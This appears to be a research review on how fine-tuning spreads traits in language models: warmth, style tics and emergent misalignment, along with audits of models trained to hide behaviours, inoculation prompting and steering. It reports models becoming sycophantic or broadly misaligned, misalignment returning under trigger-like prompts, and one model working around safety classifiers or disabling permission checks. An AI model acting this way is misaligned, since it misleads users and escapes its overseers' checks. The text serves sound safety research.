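The full version left the models warmer than before fine-tuning, and in most comparisons they complied with harmful requests less often than after ordinary warm training. Three of the eight differences were statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, as were five of eight in a repeat with mental-health conversations.

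Changing only the user's messages also made the models safer than ordinary warm training did, but they gained less warmth or none. Cheung and Yang attribute the gain in safety to the disagreeable users. However, the user-only version also keeps the original replies, so the gain could come from leaving out the warm ones. Testing the untested combination in the table would distinguish between these explanations.

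Tone may also have affected the scoring. For direct requests, a program counted a reply as harmful unless it contained one of about 30 refusal phrases, including "I'm sorry", so it could count a sympathetic reply as a refusal. One published example of a safe reply expresses regret, claims not to understand the request and offers to help if the user explains further.

### Unpopular tastes and bad language

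Tan and colleagues produced emergent misalignment by fine-tuning models to state unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for recorder solos. Unlike warmth and agreement, these tastes and a desire to harm people have no obvious connection. A stated taste is a content trait, but a harmless one, so the model can't simply be extending a harmful habit to new subjects.

Tan and colleagues propose that the model nonetheless infers bad intent from these answers and shifts away from its default persona. Misalignment fell when they used a form of inoculation prompting, in which a system prompt during training described the model as "a malicious, evil assistant". These models still expressed the unpopular tastes afterwards, so a model can learn the tastes with less misalignment. This also makes it less likely that the LLM judge was merely marking down strange opinions.

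Other harmless but unwelcome habits seem to have similar effects. The forum post *Will Any Crap Cause Emergent Misalignment?* describes the same result, obtained on the first attempt, from training on answers that mention excrement but give no harmful advice. Another forum post, *Profanity causes emergent misalignment, but with qualitatively different results than insecure code*, examines swearing, which is closer to a pure style because deleting a swear word usually leaves the claim intact. Its author concludes that the model adopts a new persona, but not the same one that insecure code brings out.

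Swearing is difficult to study with an LLM judge. The same author reports that judges scored profane answers with a bias even when told to evaluate only the content. Some of the apparent misalignment may therefore come from the judge's bias against swearing. Removing the swear words from each answer before scoring it would test this, and a program could remove most of them.

### Shared directions, inferred personas and confounded data

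A geometric explanation starts from the model's hidden states, which are points in a space with thousands of dimensions. Researchers estimate a trait's direction in that space by taking the average state over examples that show the trait and subtracting the average over examples that don't. If the directions for warmth and compliance meet at an angle $\theta$, moving a state a distance $a$ along the warmth direction also moves it

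$$a \cos\theta$$

along the compliance direction. With a cosine of 0.85, most of the movement carries over, and with a cosine of 0.03 almost none does.

Cheung and Yang measured the size of this cosine in four models. In Llama-3.1-8B it was 0.846 before fine-tuning, 0.029 after ordinary warm training and 0.026 after training on their safer data. In the other three models it was below 0.08 from the start. These results support the explanation only weakly, and Cheung and Yang call the analysis exploratory. Ordinary warm training separated the directions almost as completely as the safer data did, and in Qwen it separated them more. It also raised compliance with direct requests in two models, at least one of which must have started with a cosine below 0.08.

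Evidence from emergent misalignment also counts against a single direction for bad behaviour. Betley, Warncke and Sztyber-Betley (2026) found that models trained on insecure code typically still refuse explicitly harmful requests, while models trained to comply with such requests don't become broadly misaligned. *megasilverfist's shortform*, a follow-up to the profanity experiment, reports at least two clusters of misalignment directions. These results are compatible with several shared directions, but an explanation based on several would need a way to predict which one a dataset will affect.

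The idea of an inferred persona can supply such a prediction, because it holds that training moves the model towards whatever character would most naturally have written the answers. Popular and unpopular tastes have the same format and are equally harmless, but they suggest different speakers, and only training on the unpopular ones produced misalignment. The warm rewriting prompt asked for a close friend's voice, and close friends are often least willing to contradict someone who is sad. A persona could also take the form of a direction in the hidden states, so the two explanations are compatible. The weakness of the persona account is that it could also have explained the opposite result. If warm training had made models more honest with sad users, one could have attributed this to good friends telling the truth.

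A confound in the data could also explain the results, without a shared direction or a character. The rewriting may have added unfounded reassurance, or fine-tuning on any long conversations may reduce accuracy on short questions. The results from training on the original replies make a confound the best explanation for small models' loss of accuracy on ordinary questions. It explains the results with unpopular tastes less well, given the result with popular ones. The persona account is more convincing there, although it rests on only a few experiments.

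Training on warm replies that disagree with the user would help to separate the persona account from the confound. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest using answers from skilled therapists, who can be kind without confirming a mistaken belief. If a model trained on these answers became just as warm but corrected sad, mistaken users as often as the original model did, the earlier errors would have come from what the previous training answers said or the sort of friend they implied. Developers could then keep the warm tone by choosing better examples.

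## Why leaked style is a different concern from leaked content

A model that replies in capitals when nobody asked for them and a model that recommends a risky investment unprompted have both leaked a trained trait. Dymkiewicz and colleagues score both traits on the same 0-to-100 scale. But two models with equal scores can need very different treatment, because the traits differ in who might want them, what harm they do, how easily people notice them, how they affect other measurements and what counts as fixing them.

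### Who might want the trait

French, verse and capitals are all correct when a user asks for them. The aim is therefore to limit where a style appears, and a model that can no longer produce it on request has a new fault. In one test, Dymkiewicz and colleagues used a model trained on French answers in capitals. Its capitals score was 90.6 under the instruction used in training, but only 14.0 under other requests for capitals. Both conditions include a request for capitals, so neither score counts towards leakage. The model could have a low leakage score and still disappoint most users who ask for capitals in their own words.

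If the trait were dangerous medical advice rather than a style, a score of 14.0 on direct request would be better than 90.6 but still too high.

Instructions in deployed products also allow for wanted uses of a style. The Codex instruction about goblins, which Engadget quoted, has an exception for queries where creatures are relevant. A similar exception would be strange in a rule against recommending unsafe doses. Some people, such as a novelist writing an incompetent doctor, do have a use for dangerous advice, but they are rare enough that a developer can start from a general ban and add exceptions.

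### What a leak costs

The total harm from a leak depends on how many replies contain it and how much harm each one does. Suppose a product sends ten million replies a day, and each contains an unwanted joke that takes two seconds to read. Together, users lose about 5,600 hours a day, although no one loses much. If one reply in a million contains dangerous advice, only ten people a day receive it, but one of them may be badly hurt.

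Developers watch for content faults at rates where a verbal habit would go unnoticed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of the same model, reports that the model worked around safety classifiers or ran helper agents with permission checks disabled in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. A mention of a goblin in one reply out of 10,000 would hardly be worth reporting, and OpenAI describes a single "little goblin" as harmless, even charming.

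Style can cause more serious trouble when a program reads the reply. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) asked language models to compare answers and return a verdict of "A", "B" or "tie" in JSON, a text format that programs can read. A judge with a habit of writing in capitals would label its verdict "VERDICT" instead of "verdict". JSON labels are case-sensitive, so a program looking for the lower-case label would find nothing, even if the judgement was correct. A judge with a habit of writing in Spanish might return "empate" instead of "tie", which the program would not recognise.

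### Who looks for it

A style habit that appears in half of all replies is easy to notice, since the chance that ten replies contain no example is about one in a thousand. Many content traits appear only when a particular subject comes up, so a tester can read hundreds of ordinary replies without seeing such a trait.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters. They trained 56 versions of Llama-3.3-70B, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours and not to admit to it. An AI agent then questioned each model and made ten guesses about its behaviour, and a run succeeded if any guess was right. With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. It reliably found flattery, self-promotion and attempts at emotional bonding, which show up in ordinary replies. Scepticism of AI regulation shows only when specific legislation comes up, and in one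 version trained to have it, the agent found it in 1 run out of 16.

Most of these behaviours are content traits, including the ones the agent found easily. Those were easy to find because they showed up in ordinary replies, as leaked styles usually do.

Someone still has to check for leaked style. Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 runs to over 200 pages, but its contents list has no heading for writing style, formatting or reply language. The closest is "Character traits", a part of the behavioural audit that may cover tone. Anthropic states in the card that Claude typically answers in the user's language, but the contents list has no heading for a test of this. The multilingual section covers performance on two benchmarks.

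OpenAI opens its card for GPT-6 Astra with seven points about safety, none about style. The closest result is that Astra is less likely than earlier models to add excessive or judgemental caveats. By contrast, some very narrow content risks get their own section. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi's commentary on a later Anthropic card, lists a section on the model's tendency to publish harmful content to public package registries, where programmers download shared code.

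Anthropic has described style in at least one card, the one for Claude Mythos Preview, which has a new, largely qualitative section. According to *Section 7*, an outside summary, the new section contains staff impressions offered as "illustrative (not evidential)" and the model's own account of its habits, including dense, technical prose, based on internal discussions about it. In Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the claim that the new models communicate more clearly is also an impression from testers. The announcement gives a figure for speed but none with this claim.

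System cards are mainly safety documents, so developers may measure style without publishing the results. But OpenAI contrasts the goblins with bugs that show up as a falling evaluation score or a spike in a training metric, and it began counting creature words only after users complained. Outsiders can check some style traits when a developer publishes the behavior it expects. *SpecEval* (2025), which audits models against their developers' written specifications, notes that OpenAI's covers subjective traits such as empathy and "rational optimism" as well as safety limits.

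### When a style change passes for a content change

Leaked style can also distort measurements of content, because LLM judges respond to it. Soumik gave five judges pairs of answers with identical content, one formatted in markdown (headings, bold type and lists) and one in plain prose. A judge could choose either answer or declare a tie, and a tie was the correct verdict. The bias score is

$$b = P(\text{prefers markdown}) - P(\text{prefers plain prose})$$

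If a tie counts as half a win for each side, the markdown answer's win rate is $(1+b)/2$.

| Judge | Bias towards markdown | Win rate for markdown |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | 86% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | 84% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | +0.40 | 70% |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | 55% |

Suppose fine-tuning teaches a model to use markdown and changes nothing else. Gemini 2.5 Pro, judging pairs of answers that differ only in markdown, would pick the new model's answer over the old one's 88% of the time, and a developer could easily conclude that the answers had improved. The judges date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may behave differently.

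People seem less swayed by markdown than the judges are, although the evidence is thin. Two annotators looked at 30 of the pairs and chose markdown 57% of the time on average, while every judge except GPT-4o chose it 73% to 97% of the time. With 30 pairs, the human figure could be off by about 18 points in either direction, so the gap is convincing for the judge at 97% but not for the one at 73%. An average near half could also hide strong preferences that cancel out.

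A common remedy for judge bias is to ask the judge twice, swapping the order of the answers the second time. This can't remove a preference for markdown, because the formatted answer is still formatted after the swap. Soumik combined swapping with a scoring rubric and step-by-step reasoning, which raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's agreement with human preferences by 7.5 points, to 71.0%, on a general set of comparisons. That result doesn't show how much of the style bias remained.

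Converting both answers to plain text before judging would remove the markdown problem, and lower-casing them would do the same for capitals. No program can do this for tone. *Style Wins, Substance Loses* (2026) describes another approach for judges of scientific ideas. Its benchmark presents the same idea in different styles to test whether the score changes. An added module extracts information about a text's style and warns the judge not to be influenced by it.

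Scoring errors can also make a model look worse than it is. In the earlier experiment with a distracting Hindi sentence, automatic scoring counted many correct answers as hallucinations because they were in the wrong script. A style leak can therefore look like an improvement or a decline in content, depending on the style and the judge.

### What counts as a repair

A developer can hide a style within minutes by adding an instruction to the system prompt. Breunig (2026), in *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt*, compared the formatting rules for two versions of Claude, using a public collection of leaked prompts. The Fable 5 prompt banned bullet points from reports and explanations unless the user asked for a list. The Fable 5.1 prompt instead allowed lists where they help with complicated material, but required minimal formatting whenever someone asks for it. Anthropic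 may have relaxed the rule because the newer model overused bullets less, or because the company wanted more bullets. The prompts alone can't show which, because the model changed too.

The habit may reappear wherever the instruction is missing, as with the goblin line in Codex. This may not matter much for bullet points, because the developer can add another instruction.

Companies also use system prompt instructions as a quick fix for content problems. Safety instructions in the system prompt of claude.ai, Anthropic's chat product, improved Mythos 5.1's handling of harmful requests in both single messages and longer conversations. Anthropic also reported in June 2026 that updates to that prompt had largely dealt with problems in Mythos 5, including in some areas of child safety, but it still planned to address them in training for future models. Instructions can therefore hide both style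 and content traits, but they are only a temporary fix for serious content faults.

*Conditional misalignment*, harmful behaviour that returns when a prompt resembles one from training, shows why leaked style and leaked content are different concerns. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) describes models that learned an invented word for a "quarantined" setting and were then trained on risky advice with that word in the system prompt. Before the training on risky advice, each of four test prompts produced misaligned answers at most 2% of the time. Afterwards, the rate was higher with every prompt that contained the word. Prompts that negated the instruction or replaced the word with an English synonym often brought the behaviour back too, though the strength of the effect varied widely between training runs.

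Kwon and colleagues saw suppressed capitals return in much the same way. Users who get a reply in capitals by accident can ask for it again in lower case, but they may not know that anything went wrong if the model accidentally gives them risky advice.

### The case against a sharp division

The two kinds of leak often have the same cause. *SpecEval* reports that an April 2025 update to GPT-4o made the model more sycophantic, contrary to OpenAI's specification, and that OpenAI blamed the way it had weighted feedback signals. OpenAI also traced the odd goblin metaphors to a badly chosen training signal, a reward for a nerdy personality.

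Traits can also affect each other during training. Tan and colleagues found that suppressing Spanish changed how strongly models learned to write in capitals, for reasons they couldn't identify. Both traits are stylistic, but nothing in the training method would limit such effects to style.

A style can bring content with it, as the experiments on warmth suggest for sad or mistaken users, or leave content out. The summary of Mythos Preview's habits describes compressed prose that makes assumptions about what the reader shares with the model. If an explanation skips a step because an expert wouldn't need it, an editor has to add a claim to help a beginner, which is more than a change of style under the rewriting test.

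The strongest practical reason to take a harmless tic seriously is that it may have the same source as a harmful change. For instance, the half-translated training examples that caused Claude's unexpected Russian replies probably also taught the model to guess a user's native language from slight clues, which means making assumptions about the user, not just writing differently.

A style can also be a sign that a model is failing at its current task. TechSpot's *Newer AI models are swearing more, and it usually means they're failing* (2026) covers a report by the evaluation company Vals, which found that models swear when stuck, mostly to themselves. Counting swear words might therefore be an easy way to find runs that need attention. Swearing is weaker evidence of a training fault, however, because a difficult task could cause it by itself.

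Audits of planted behaviours show how hard it is to interpret a visible tic. One *AuditBench* behaviour, "Increasing Pep", makes the model much more enthusiastic as a conversation goes on, which is mostly a style trait. Some agents had summaries of test conversations that described the growing enthusiasm, but they misread it as sycophancy. Sheshadri and colleagues count this as a failure because only identifying the planted behaviour earned credit. The scoring doesn't measure whether the models had also become more agreeable. Given the results on warmth, the agents' guess was at least worth checking.

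*AuditBench* also can't show whether a tic helps investigators find a second fault from the same data, because Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour deliberately and gave each model only one. Some planted behaviours may be too weak to find. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 *AuditBench* models, with Qwen3-14B as a control. Only 7 showed their behaviour on more than 50% of the prompts meant to trigger it and clearly more often than the control did. The main audits used Llama models, so the share may differ there.

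A better experiment would train one group of models on data with both a verbal tic and a subtle bias, and another group on the same data without the tic. If investigators found the bias more often in the first group, that would be direct evidence that visible habits help them find subtle biases.

### Mechanism and consequences

Leaked style and leaked content differ in acceptability and harm because their consequences differ. Those consequences depend on what the reader wanted and what happens after the reply, so the same capital letters can be a joke in a chat and a failure in an automated system. Repair differs mostly for the same reason. Instructions hide both kinds of trait and both can return, but a developer can tolerate an occasional mention of a goblin more easily than an occasional dangerous dose.

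Leaked style is easier to detect than leaked content because of the traits themselves. Almost any reply can be in capitals, while advice about extreme sports needs a suitable question, so a leaked style has more chances to appear. A tester also needs no specialist knowledge to recognize it. However, a style this noticeable can also influence a judge who should be scoring something else. None of this requires a separate learning process for style, since the same training teaches a model both creature metaphors and bad investment tips.

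A leak's consequences are a good guide to how urgently a developer should fix it. But style and content leak through the same mechanism, which is a reason to investigate a leak before hiding it. Adding "never mention goblins" to a system prompt takes a minute, but it removes a clue that might have led someone to check what else the same training changed.

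## Inoculation prompting: separating two traits by asking for the unwanted one

Inoculation prompting changes the training prompts but not the answers. The developer writes an instruction that requests the undesired trait, adds it to the training prompts, fine-tunes as usual, and leaves it out when testing or using the model. This is useful when the wanted and unwanted traits occur in the same answers, because filtering can't separate them.

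Suppose a developer wants the capitals from the Spanish capitals dataset but not the Spanish. The example about Natalia's clips keeps its English question and its answer, and gains a system prompt: "You always speak in Spanish." Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on a full set of examples like this, then tested it on general chat prompts without the added line. The model almost never replied in Spanish but still often wrote in capitals, although no training answer was in English. They trained another copy with "You always capitalize your responses." It replied in Spanish and almost never in capitals. (One could take that instruction to mean only that a reply should start with a capital letter, but it evidently worked.)

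Wichers and colleagues, who developed the method at about the same time, put the instruction in the user's message. In their early trials, this harmed the model's abilities less than putting it in the system prompt.

### What the prompt leaves to learn

The earlier loss calculation for Spanish capitals, in which Spanish added 4.6 nats and capitals added 6.9, gives a simple reason why this might work. Suppose the instruction to speak Spanish raises the probability of Spanish from 0.01 to 0.95 and leaves that of capitals at 0.001. The loss from style is then

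$$-\ln 0.95 - \ln 0.001 \approx 0.05 + 6.91 = 6.96 \text{ nats}$$

Capitals now account for 99% of this loss, up from 60%. The slope of the loss, $1-p$, is now 0.05 for Spanish and 0.999 for capitals, so training initially pushes about 20 times harder on the capitals.

Tan and colleagues propose much the same mechanism. An instruction that requests a trait makes the trait less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to show it everywhere. *Shifting the Gradient* measures this surprise directly for a content trait, a malicious character labelled "evil". On answers in that character, Qwen2.5-7B had an average loss of 3.70 nats per token before any training. Instructions to be evil lowered this to 3.36, while neutral instructions raised it slightly, to 3.83.

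The wording of the instruction matters, as this explanation predicts. When Tan and colleagues trained models on insecure code, two prompts that described bad behaviour prevented most of the emergent misalignment. A similarly worded prompt that didn't mention faulty code failed to do so, as did a meaningless string.

In a subliminal learning experiment by Tan and colleagues, training GPT-4.1 on number lists from an owl-loving model raised the rate at which it named the owl as its favourite animal from about 10% to 25%. A prompt about hating owls prevented this, but a prompt about loving birds did not. An inoculation prompt may therefore not need to request the trait, if it makes the training answers more probable in some other way. Tan and colleagues suspect that the model was mainly learning to give more weight to the word "owl".

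The training loss measures only how the model behaves when the instruction is present. A model that sees "You always speak in Spanish" before every capitalized answer could learn to write in capitals generally, or only when told to speak Spanish. Both habits reduce the loss equally, but only the general one is useful to the developer.

### How well Spanish and capitals came apart

In GPT-4.1, the instruction to speak Spanish also made the model learn to write in capital letters less strongly. Tan and colleagues report that this didn't happen when they repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5-7B, but the Qwen results depend on the test prompt. The last column below is 100% minus the two published rates.

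| Inoculated trait | Test prompt | English in capitals | Spanish without capitals | Both traits or neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Helpful assistant | 1% | 3% | 96% |
| Spanish | Helpful assistant | 35% | 4% | 61% |
| Capitals | Helpful assistant | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| None | Helpful assistant, "Be concise" | 2% | 0% | 98% |
| Spanish | Helpful assistant, "Be concise" | 75% | 0% | 25% |
| Capitals | Helpful assistant, "Be concise" | 0% | 96% | 4% |

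Inoculating against capitals worked almost perfectly under both test prompts. Inoculating against Spanish produced the intended all-caps English in three-quarters of replies under "Be concise", but in only about a third under the plainer prompt. Most of the other replies under the plainer prompt were either in all-caps Spanish or in English with ordinary capitalization. The published rates don't distinguish these two failures.

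The difference between the traits may arise because the model was trained on capitals only in Spanish words. To write English in capitals, it has to generalise to tokens that never appeared in the training answers, whereas it could already write Spanish without capitals. If this is right, the model inoculated against Spanish should use capitals more reliably when a user asks for a reply in Spanish.

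The one-word test shows the two traits separating during training. As the model trained under the Spanish instruction, the log-probability of English answers in capitals, such as "WATER", quickly rose to nearly zero (near-certainty), while that of ordinary Spanish answers, such as "Agua", soon levelled off. Training under the capitals instruction gave the opposite pattern. The test prompt was "Respond in a single word", so the model showed the desired trait without the training prompt. A one-word answer is an easy test, however, because it ends before the model can drift back to its usual style.

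Traits are easier to separate when they appear in different examples. Tan and colleagues used a dataset of half Spanish and half French answers and added "You always speak in Spanish" to the Spanish half only. GPT-4.1 then reliably answered in French, and adding a French instruction to the French half instead made it answer in Spanish. On a similar mixture of German and Spanish, Qwen assigned a high probability to the language whose examples had no instruction after fewer than 50 training steps. Half the examples in these mixtures directly show the model what to do when the instruction is absent, which makes this a much less demanding test than separating co-occurring traits, where no example shows this.

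### Alice and Bob

If an inoculation prompt works because the model expects the unwanted trait under that prompt, then training the model to expect a trait under a new prompt should make the new prompt work too. Tan and colleagues tested this with Qwen2.5-7B. They first trained it to answer in capitals under the system prompt "You are Alice.", in Spanish under "You are Bob.", and in ordinary English under "You are a helpful assistant." They then fine-tuned it on Spanish answers written in capitals, using either the Alice or the Bob prompt as the inoculation prompt.

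"You are Bob." worked about as well as a direct instruction to speak Spanish, although it doesn't mention a language. "You are Alice." was a weaker replacement for the capitals instruction. It made ordinary Spanish answers more likely under a neutral prompt, but their average log-probability levelled off at around −5 (a probability of about 0.7%).

Another version of the experiment tests more directly whether the name alone could be acting as a cue. The model first learned to speak German as Alice and Spanish as Bob. The researchers then trained it on German answers only.

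| First stage | Prompt with the German answers | Language as Bob afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Alice speaks German, Bob speaks Spanish | "You are a helpful assistant." | German |
| Alice speaks German, Bob speaks Spanish | "You always speak German." | Spanish |
| Alice speaks German, Bob speaks Spanish | "You are Alice." | Spanish |
| None | "You are Alice." | German |

The last two rows use the same prompt and the same German answers, but Alice's name confined the German only when the model already associated Alice with speaking German. So not every fixed prompt can confine a habit.

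But the first stage also gave Bob a language of his own and taught the model that a name in the system prompt determines the reply language. A better control would keep both of these changes but have Alice speak Italian in the first stage. If German training under Alice's name then affected Bob, the match between Alice and German would explain the original result.

### A formula for what carries over

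Wichers and colleagues derived a formula that separates what the model learns under the instruction from what it keeps afterwards. In simplified notation,

$$T_{\text{after}} - T_{\text{before}} = k\,(T_{\text{data}} - T_{\text{prompted}})$$

$T_{\text{before}}$ and $T_{\text{after}}$ are the model's scores for a trait under a neutral prompt, before and after training. $T_{\text{data}}$ is the trait's level in the training answers, and $T_{\text{prompted}}$ is the original model's score under the inoculation prompt. The difference in brackets is how much the model still has to learn, and $k$ is the share of that change that also appears under the neutral prompt. The formula assumes that training continues until the model matches its training answers.

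The invented scores below show how the formula applies when a developer wants a model to be playful but not brief and uses "Write a brief response" as the inoculation prompt.

| | Brevity | Playfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, neutral prompt | 30 | 20 |
| Original model, told to be brief | 78 | 20 |
| Training answers | 80 | 70 |
| After training, $k = 0.9$ | 32 | 65 |
| After training, $k = 0.1$ | 30 | 25 |

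With $k = 0.9$, the model learns to be playful and the length of its responses hardly changes. With $k = 0.1$, almost everything the model learns depends on the instruction, so it learns neither trait in any useful sense. If we measured only brevity, the second model would look better.

In the real experiment with this pair, GPT-4.1 mini gained almost as much playfulness as it did from ordinary fine-tuning, but almost none of the brevity. The formula also implies that if "Write a brief response" produced answers shorter than those in the training data, training would teach the model to write longer ones. Wichers and colleagues report a case of this in their brevity scores.

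When empathy was the desired trait and playfulness the unwanted one, inoculation prevented the playfulness but also most of the empathy. These two traits tend to occur together, so an instruction to be playful also makes the model more empathetic and leaves it less empathy to learn from training. For example, if the instruction raised the empathy score from 40 to 65 and the training answers scored 70, only 5 of the original 30 points would be left to learn. This can happen even if the model doesn't tie anything to the training prompt, and a higher $k$ would do little to fix it.

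Wichers and colleagues estimated $k$ by scoring eight traits, including confidence, optimism and scepticism, for each of two datasets and two inoculation prompts. Most of the 32 estimates were close to 1, though $k$ was somewhat lower for large changes. So in these runs, most of what GPT-4.1 mini learned under the inoculation prompt remained after the prompt was removed.

The same paper has a good example of inoculation reducing a style trait but not the content trait behind it. The researchers trained Gemma 2B, a small open model, on 1,000 maths conversations like the flattery data described earlier, in which the user is always right and the assistant praises them. The trained model also agreed with users whose answers were wrong. Inoculation prompts that requested praise, such as "Give a gushy response to the user", made it praise these users less often, but most of the prompts left its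 agreement with wrong answers unchanged or increased it.

Prompts that treated the user's solution as correct reduced the agreement, but small changes in wording mattered. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence with "Respond" in place of "Behave".

Wichers and colleagues recommend choosing an inoculation prompt by how strongly it produces the undesired trait in the original model. Across four tasks, none of which involved a pure style trait, this strength correlated with how well the prompt worked in training (0.57 to 0.90). In the flattery experiment, every prompt that failed to increase agreement in the original model also failed as an inoculation prompt. Some prompts that increased agreement a lot failed too, so the test is better at ruling out bad prompts than at finding good ones.

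### When a fixed prompt suppresses both traits

A value of $k$ near 1 means conditionalization is weak, and a value near 0 means the traits have become tied to the training prompt. Conditionalization was much stronger in the experiments behind the definition given earlier than in those of Wichers and colleagues. The earlier-mentioned experiments replicated seven setups from the two original inoculation papers, mostly on Qwen2.5 models, and compared three kinds of training prompt: one fixed inoculation prompt, thousands of rephrasings of it, and irrelevant sentences, such as a fact about bismuth or Venus.

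When French was paired with capitals, and poetic style with scepticism, a single fixed inoculation prompt almost entirely suppressed the desired trait along with the undesired one. With more rephrasings of the prompt, the French and the poetic style returned, while the capitals and the scepticism stayed low. In most of the other setups, rephrasing also brought back the undesired trait.

Some irrelevant prompts partly or fully suppressed traits in the French and playful pair and the poetic and sceptical pair. Suppression was stronger when the test prompt differed more from the training prompt and when there was more training data. One would expect both trends if the model were learning to use the prompt as a cue.

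On Spanish capitals, irrelevant prompts suppressed neither trait, and both traits spread to general chat more than after training with a neutral prompt. A fixed inoculation prompt still reduced both the desired and the undesired trait. Rephrasing it restored the desired trait but also increased the undesired one. Since irrelevant prompts didn't suppress the desired trait here, fixed wording alone can't explain why the inoculation prompt did.

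The experimenters suggest how the prompt's meaning and its role as a cue could work together. A chat model can already follow an instruction to write in capitals, so training can reduce the loss quickly by strengthening the existing link between the instruction and the trait. With the loss reduced, training does less to make writing in capitals a general habit. The desired trait can then become attached to the same instruction.

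The formula also shows why rephrasing has a downside. Varying the prompt makes each wording a less reliable cue, which raises $k$ for both traits. This matters little if the undesired trait has only 2 points left to learn, since even a $k$ of 1 leaks just 2 points, but with 30 points left, raising $k$ from 0.1 to 0.9 increases the leak from 3 points to 27. Some of the rephrasings are probably also weaker requests than the original, which leaves more of the undesired trait to learn.

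Inoculation did better in one setup that combined a habit of citing sources with bad medical advice. The inoculation prompt reduced the undesired trait, emergent misalignment, and increased the rate of citation. The experimenters think misalignment may have made the model less likely to cite sources, so reducing it led to more citation. Some pairs of traits may therefore be easy to separate because they compete.

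They also warn about prompts that describe everything in the training answers. For instance, the prompt "You always answer in Spanish capitals" would already make both traits probable, leaving little loss for training to reduce on either. The resulting model would show neither trait, which might look like successful inoculation to someone checking only the undesired one. In some of the setups, this made it hard to tell selective learning from a lack of learning.

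### Preventative steering and "evil" answers in capitals

Preventative steering adds the undesired trait through the model's activations instead of its prompt. Researchers first estimate the trait's direction, $v$, from differences in average activations, as described earlier. During training they replace the activation $h$ at one layer with

$$\tilde{h} = h + \epsilon v$$

at every token, where $\epsilon$ sets the strength. They remove the vector after training.

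*Shifting the Gradient* compares the two methods on Qwen2.5-7B using malicious answers written entirely in capitals. The capitals are the desired trait, so a selective method should prevent the malice but keep the capitals.

| Training | Capitals | "Evil" score |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 99.4% | 91.9 |
| Inoculation, three prompts | 54.8% | 31.5 |
| Preventative steering, $\epsilon = 2$ | 50.8% | 37.5 |

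Each method removed roughly 60% of the malice, but also nearly half the capitals. The losses of capitals are similar partly because the researchers chose the smallest set of inoculation prompts that preserved at least half the capitals, then picked the steering strength that came closest to matching that loss. With only one prompt, or with a steering strength of 3 or more, the malice almost disappeared, but the model also failed to learn the capitals. The table therefore shows one possible trade-off between removing the malice and keeping the capitals, and a developer could choose another.

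Using fewer prompts also gave much stronger protection in a test on flattery. The score was 94.1 after ordinary fine-tuning, 41.1 with three inoculation prompts in rotation, and 5.6 on average with a single prompt. This agrees with the finding that rephrasing often brings back the undesired trait. A single prompt is the most consistent cue, which seems to explain much of its effect.

But a consistent cue wasn't enough by itself. When the researchers trained on the malicious answers with a single neutral instruction or a random sentence, the model kept 95% to 97% of the malice it learned without protection. With prompts requesting flattery, it kept 66% on average, and final scores ranged from 12.1 to 84.0. Like the experiments with rephrased prompts, these results suggest that a prompt's meaning and its consistency as a cue both matter. The irrelevant prompts had more effect when the researchers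 also changed the system prompt for the test, so the apparent disagreement about these prompts may largely reflect how much the test conditions differed from the training conditions.

The choice of which tokens count towards the loss also affects selectivity. The two original inoculation papers trained their GPT models through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which counts only the tokens of the answer. The comparison with steering counted the prompt as well:

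$$L_{\text{all}} = -\sum_j \log p(x_j \mid x_{<j}) + L_{\text{answer}}$$

Here $x_j$ is the $j$-th token of the prompt, including the inoculation instruction and the user's question, and $L_{\text{answer}}$ is the usual loss on the answer. Including the prompt tokens in the loss made inoculation suppress co-occurring traits more strongly. This is plausibly because the extra term trains the model to predict the inoculation instruction, which appears repeatedly in the data. That training may make it easier for the model to use the instruction as a cue for everything that follows, including the desired trait. The effect didn't appear in every dataset, so it isn't a general explanation for poor selectivity.

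The two methods have similar results but change training differently. At $\epsilon = 2$, steering raised the average loss on malicious answers from 3.70 to 3.97 nats per token, whereas inoculation lowered it. The steered model is more evil than the data require, so training pushes its activations back the other way. Wichers and colleagues' formula describes a similar case, where an instruction to be brief makes the answers shorter than those in the training data and the model learns to write more.

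This pushback would explain why steering can weaken a trait that the model already has. When the researchers continued training a malicious model on malicious answers, steering left its score 61 points lower than unprotected training did. Inoculation with three prompts made a difference of only 0.7 points, though single prompts modestly reduced the trait in models with a milder version of it. Steering may suit a developer who wants to reduce an existing habit and can accept lower scores on other traits.

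The pushback is at most part of the explanation. Removing the part of the training signal along the trait vector weakened steering's protection but didn't eliminate it, and the malice score rose from 23.6 to 43.2 in a short run. The same change had almost no effect on inoculation.

Steering also worked when the undesired trait was a style. It reduced pirate speech in Qwen3-4B from 95.2 to 2.5, and both methods reduced capitals in Qwen2.5-7B. But steering against hallucination in Qwen3-4B lowered the score only from 99.2 to 98.5, so success with a style trait is weak evidence of success with a content trait.

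### Which prompts bring the capitals back

An inoculated model may still show the undesired trait when a later prompt resembles the one from training. Kwon and colleagues found that similarity in the model's internal state, rather than in the prompts' meaning, best predicted the return of capitals.

A developer who tests for leaks only with variations on the inoculation prompt may therefore miss some. The test set should also include prompts with no obvious connection to typography, such as "Write like a royal herald."

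The capitals may have returned because inoculation taught the model to use them in response to a certain kind of cue, or because the prompt produces them even without fine-tuning. One of the 20 test prompts asks for the style of an emergency alert, which an unmodified Qwen might also write partly in capitals. Running the same prompts on the original model would help separate these causes, since only an increase over its rate can come from training.

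Kwon and colleagues make this comparison for emergent misalignment. Their inoculated 7-billion-parameter models gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time without a system prompt and 48.1% of the time with the training prompt, "You are a malicious, evil assistant."

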